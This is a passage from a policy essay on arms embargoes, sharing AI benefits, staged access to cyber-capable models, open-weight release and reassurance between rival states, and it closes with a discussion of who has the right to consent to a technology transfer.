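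Weapons also got past the embargo. Iran sent some to Bosnia through Croatia, and the United States chose not to object. Croatia rearmed too, and in August 1995 it retook most of the territory that Serb forces held there, while well over 100,000 Serbs fled. Croatian and Bosnian advances and NATO bombing helped bring about the peace agreement that November. Rearmament therefore probably helped end the war, but it also contributed to another mass displacement.

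After the war, the former enemies agreed to limit heavy weapons in a ratio of 5:2:2 for Yugoslavia (by then only Serbia and Montenegro), Croatia and Bosnia. Unlike the embargo, these limits dealt directly with the imbalance. They required every side to count and destroy weapons, which is much easier to arrange after a war than during one.

### Whether embargoes reduce violence

Research on embargoes has found mixed results. The most relevant study, Hultman and Peksen (2017), examined deaths in African civil conflicts between 1989 and 2005. Arms embargoes in force were followed by less violence, but threats to impose them were followed by more. One possible explanation is that a group that expects to lose its suppliers attacks while it still has ammunition. If so, a supplier that intends to stop sales should do so without warning.

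Other studies are less encouraging about embargoes. Brzoska (2008) assessed 74 embargoes and found that they changed the flow of arms more often than they changed the target's policies. A 2007 study by SIPRI and Uppsala University found that targets of UN embargoes improved their behaviour in about a quarter of cases, and more often where UN peacekeepers were present. Smuggling is one reason embargoes fail. DellaVigna and La Ferrara (2010) found that share prices of arms makers based in countries with high corruption tended to rise when fighting intensified in an embargoed country, which suggests that investors expected illegal sales.

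This evidence doesn't establish whether embargoes cause the change. The Security Council does not choose its targets at random, and it may act when a war is already near its peak and violence would soon have fallen anyway. An average can also hide opposite effects. An embargo could save lives by cutting off ammunition to two evenly matched militias, but it could make a massacre easier if it leaves a heavily armed side facing a weak one.

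### Three ways to share the benefits of AI

Suppliers of AI have more options than suppliers of rifles, because they can share the gains without handing over the technology. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), distinguishes three approaches.

One option is to share the resources for developing AI: computing power, data, skilled people and knowledge of training methods. This gives recipients the most independence, and a supplier can't take knowledge back. Each resource is of limited use without the others, so chips would help most where there are already engineers and reliable electricity. Giving rivals the same number of chips could therefore widen the gap between them.

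Another option is to share access to finished systems, through applications, paid connections to a developer's servers, or published models. Price and infrastructure limit who benefits. In late 2024, moderate monthly use of one leading model cost about $18, which Dennis and colleagues put at 9 percent of monthly output per person in India and 17 percent in Ethiopia. About a third of the world's people lack reliable internet access.

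The remaining approach is to share money, through taxes, company profits or shares. Under one proposal, the Windfall Clause, AI companies would promise to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold. Recipients could spend the money on drones as well as medicine. If it all passes through the government, controlling the government becomes more valuable, which gives groups more reason to fight for it. Equal payments to every person would give groups less to fight over, unless armed groups could tax the payments. Dennis and colleagues note that bypassing a government is politically difficult, because outsiders are then deciding how to allocate resources in someone else's country.

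They recommend starting at once with digital infrastructure and with narrow applications for health, farming and public services. These are good candidates because they do little to change who would win a war, though even a phone network can affect a conflict. Pierskalla and Hollenbach (2013) found that mobile coverage in Africa made organised violence more likely, presumably because it helps fighters to coordinate. Shapiro and Weidmann (2015) found that it reduced insurgent attacks in Iraq, where informers could also use phones. The same civil technology can therefore help either side, depending on which side people want to support.

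### Monitored and revocable access

Dennis and colleagues also describe "structured access", in which a developer keeps a model closed and limits what users can do with it. If a country runs its hospitals and tax offices on such a model, whoever controls the model can threaten to cut off access. Dennis and colleagues warn that a powerful state could use such a threat to dictate policy. If the supplier can cut off one side of an internal conflict, every faction also has a reason to seek the supplier's favor.

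An international body could control access instead. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an agency that would both spread the benefits of AI and check that states regulate it, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear power. Only states that complied could import the most advanced chips. Belfield thinks this could work because many steps in the chip supply chain depend on one to three companies, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each type of controlled nuclear equipment. He assumes that the most capable AI will keep needing enormous computing power, and accepts that the proposal would make much less sense if methods that need less of it caught up.

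The chips could also enforce conditions. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose adding a tamper-resistant processor that verifies or limits what a chip does. Rivals would have to trust the design, and a bloc that hid a flaw in the licensing mechanism could use it to restrict the other bloc's chips. Two blocs could each contribute a processor, and the device would lock if the processors disagreed.

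Inspectors would still have to catch tampering. If they tested one chip in every thousand and always recognised an altered one, they would have a 63 percent chance of detecting a batch of 1,000 altered chips. Aarne and Petrie point out that someone might need to compromise only one device to extract a powerful model. Inspectors testing at the same rate would have a one in a thousand chance of finding that device. Random inspection is therefore better at preventing a secret large-scale project than a single theft.

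### The limited release of GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI tried staged access with GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated "Critical" for cyber capabilities. OpenAI uses this rating for models that can, for example, find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. The company released the model but gave its full cyber abilities only to a small group of testers. Fortune (2026) reports that the group included the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, and that OpenAI declined to name the companies.

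OpenAI reasoned that defenders needed time to prepare before attackers had similar tools. It had already divided its access programme, Daybreak, into two tiers, as ITPro's *OpenAI has paused work on its Astra AI model* describes. Daybreak Blue offers general models to a wide range of defenders, and Daybreak Red offers specialised models for finding and testing flaws. In tests that Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August, the specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber answered 95 percent of advanced cyber requests, compared with 2 percent for the version for Blue users and 1.5 percent for the standard model.

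On 5 November the company introduced GPT-6 Cyber, also rated Critical, for selected Red customers, and said it would expand access over time. It completed 95 percent of the tasks on one test of remote attacks, while Astra with Blue access refused all of them, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026). Most defenders therefore still lacked the strongest tools two months after Astra's release.

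The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) reports that some security researchers complain this leaves them behind attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. Their complaint has some support. A security vendor says that in July the people responding to the attack on Hugging Face could not use the leading closed models and turned to an open-weight one.

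A rival state could reasonably regard "defenders first" as arming one side, because the US government gets early access and it attacks networks as well as defending them. The company also has a commercial interest, since Fortune reports that the company sees sales of defensive cyber tools as a critical source of revenue. An outside body with no stake in those sales would be better placed to choose the first recipients.

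A supplier can avoid part of this problem by sharing the fixes a tool produces without sharing the tool itself. GPT-6 Cyber found 81 serious flaws in the Firefox browser, and OpenAI sent proposed fixes to Mozilla, which makes the browser. Anyone who installs the update benefits, including people in countries that would never get access to the model. Clinics and governments that update slowly benefit less, since attackers can exploit the flaws in the meantime.

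### Why open release is different

A developer who keeps a model closed can still release its weights later, but cannot recall them once they are public. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a defining feature of open-weight risk. The developer also can no longer monitor how people use the model, and anyone with enough skill and computing power can remove its safeguards and share the altered version. Z.ai, a major publisher of open-weight models, helped write the framework.

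When a release can't be undone, waiting can be worthwhile even if release looks beneficial on average. Suppose a model has a 90 percent chance of doing 20 units of good a year and a 10 percent chance of doing 100 units of harm a year. Over ten years, immediate release has an expected value of 10 × (0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100) = 80 units. If the developer could learn from a year of closed use which kind of model it has, and then publish only a harmless one, the expected value would be 9 × 0.9 × 20 = 162 units.

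The example works only if a year is long enough to find out and no one else publishes a similar model meanwhile. The second condition is doubtful because open-weight models are only months behind closed ones. Waiting also has a downside for people who need independence from a foreign supplier. Tse and colleagues note that open models can work without an internet connection, keep sensitive data in the country and serve languages that large companies neglect. They conclude that developers should set stricter capability limits for open release than for closed, which seems right because an open release can't be undone.

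### Reassuring rivals who will be behind

Sometimes one rival will get the technology first whatever anyone else does. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States, in that position, could persuade other states that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, so that they do not attack while they still can.

Promises are weak because the gains from breaking them could be so large. Suppose dominance is worth 100 to an aggressive government. If breaking its word would damage its reputation by the equivalent of 30, it still gains 70. If it spends 30 on a gesture of goodwill beforehand, that doesn't restrain it later, because the money is gone whether or not it keeps its promise. But if it has placed assets worth 120 with a third party and would forfeit them by breaking the promise, it would lose 20 overall.

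Patell and Guest suggest that the assets could be AI chips in a foreign jurisdiction. The United States could use the chips remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked. But AI might make the United States so rich that it no longer cared about the chips. It might also be able to take them back by force.

They also propose measures that need no new technology. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave, and Congress could tighten its oversight of secret weapons and first strikes. These steps make a reversal more visible and awkward, but a later government could still undo them. They might also backfire, since new rules for secret AI weapons could suggest that such weapons are coming.

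More speculative measures would restrict the weapons themselves. An "active shield" would be able to fire only in response to an attack. Rivals would have to check that nobody could trick it and that the United States had no other weapons to attack with. Under "automatic degradation", a first strike by the United States would automatically disable key American assets, so an enemy would have a strong motive to fake evidence of one.

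Reassurance may not have to be perfect, because rivals are also unsure whether AI can give a decisive advantage and who would get it first. Suppose a rival expects to lose 20 in a preventive war and 100 if the United States uses such an advantage against it. It will attack if it puts the risk of the second outcome above 20 percent. If it sees a 50 percent chance that AI can give a decisive advantage, a 60 percent chance that the United States gets it first and an 80 percent chance that the United States would then use it against the rival, the risk is 24 percent. Lowering the last figure to 60 percent reduces the risk to 18 percent, and the rival doesn't attack. If the rival were certain of the first two, reassurance would have to lower the last figure below 20 percent, which is much harder. Modest measures therefore have the best chance of working if they come early, before a decisive advantage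 looks likely.

### Who has the right to decide

A supplier that withholds a technology for the recipients' own good claims to know their interests better than they do. The Brussels Act is a good reason to distrust such claims. Dennis and colleagues point to a less extreme case, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which made the world safer but preserved the advantage of the states that already had the bomb. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, argue that sharing can also serve the supplier, because it may leave recipients dependent on the United States or China. They want poorer countries to bargain together and set their own terms, perhaps led by India, which is a huge market for AI companies.

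Refusing to transfer a technology also harms people, as withholding penicillin or DDT would have. People who want a treatment can weigh the risk of a later war for themselves, and they have more at stake than the supplier does.

The best reply is that the risk often falls on people other than the recipient. They had no say in the transfer, so a supplier that refuses is not overriding their judgement. Buyers of muskets on the West African coast raided people who had not agreed to the trade. The Moriori had no part in the bargains that armed their attackers. A state or gang that accepts an AI system for cyberattacks may use it on hospitals in countries that were not consulted.

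This reply justifies limits on weapons much better than limits on medicines, whose risks to outsiders are indirect and uncertain. A supplier that uses this argument should also be willing to accept limits on itself. The signatories at Brussels were unwilling to do so. An AI company or state invites the same suspicion if it cites the safety of others but keeps a dangerous capability for its own use. Its claim would be more believable if it let an independent body review its refusals and offered the civil benefits another way.

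Consent is harder to establish when the recipients are divided. Belgrade's support for the 1991 embargo formally counted as Yugoslavia's consent, but the embargo benefited the Belgrade government's allies. Asking a majority would not have solved the problem, since a majority can vote to arm itself against a minority. Requiring every group to agree protects minorities, but it also lets one faction veto a vaccine or a power station that everyone else needs.

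Whose consent is needed should depend on what the transfer does. If people can accept or refuse something individually, as with most medical treatment, each person's consent should usually be enough, even if a chief or minister objects. The elders of the Yir Yoront had an interest in keeping steel axes from women and young men, but that gave them no right to a veto. A missile defence or a military AI changes what one group can do to another, so the group that would become more vulnerable should have a say before delivery. If that group objects, the supplier could offer it protection, send a weaker version to both sides or wait. Waiting is hardest to defend when the group asking for weapons is already under attack, as Bosnia was.
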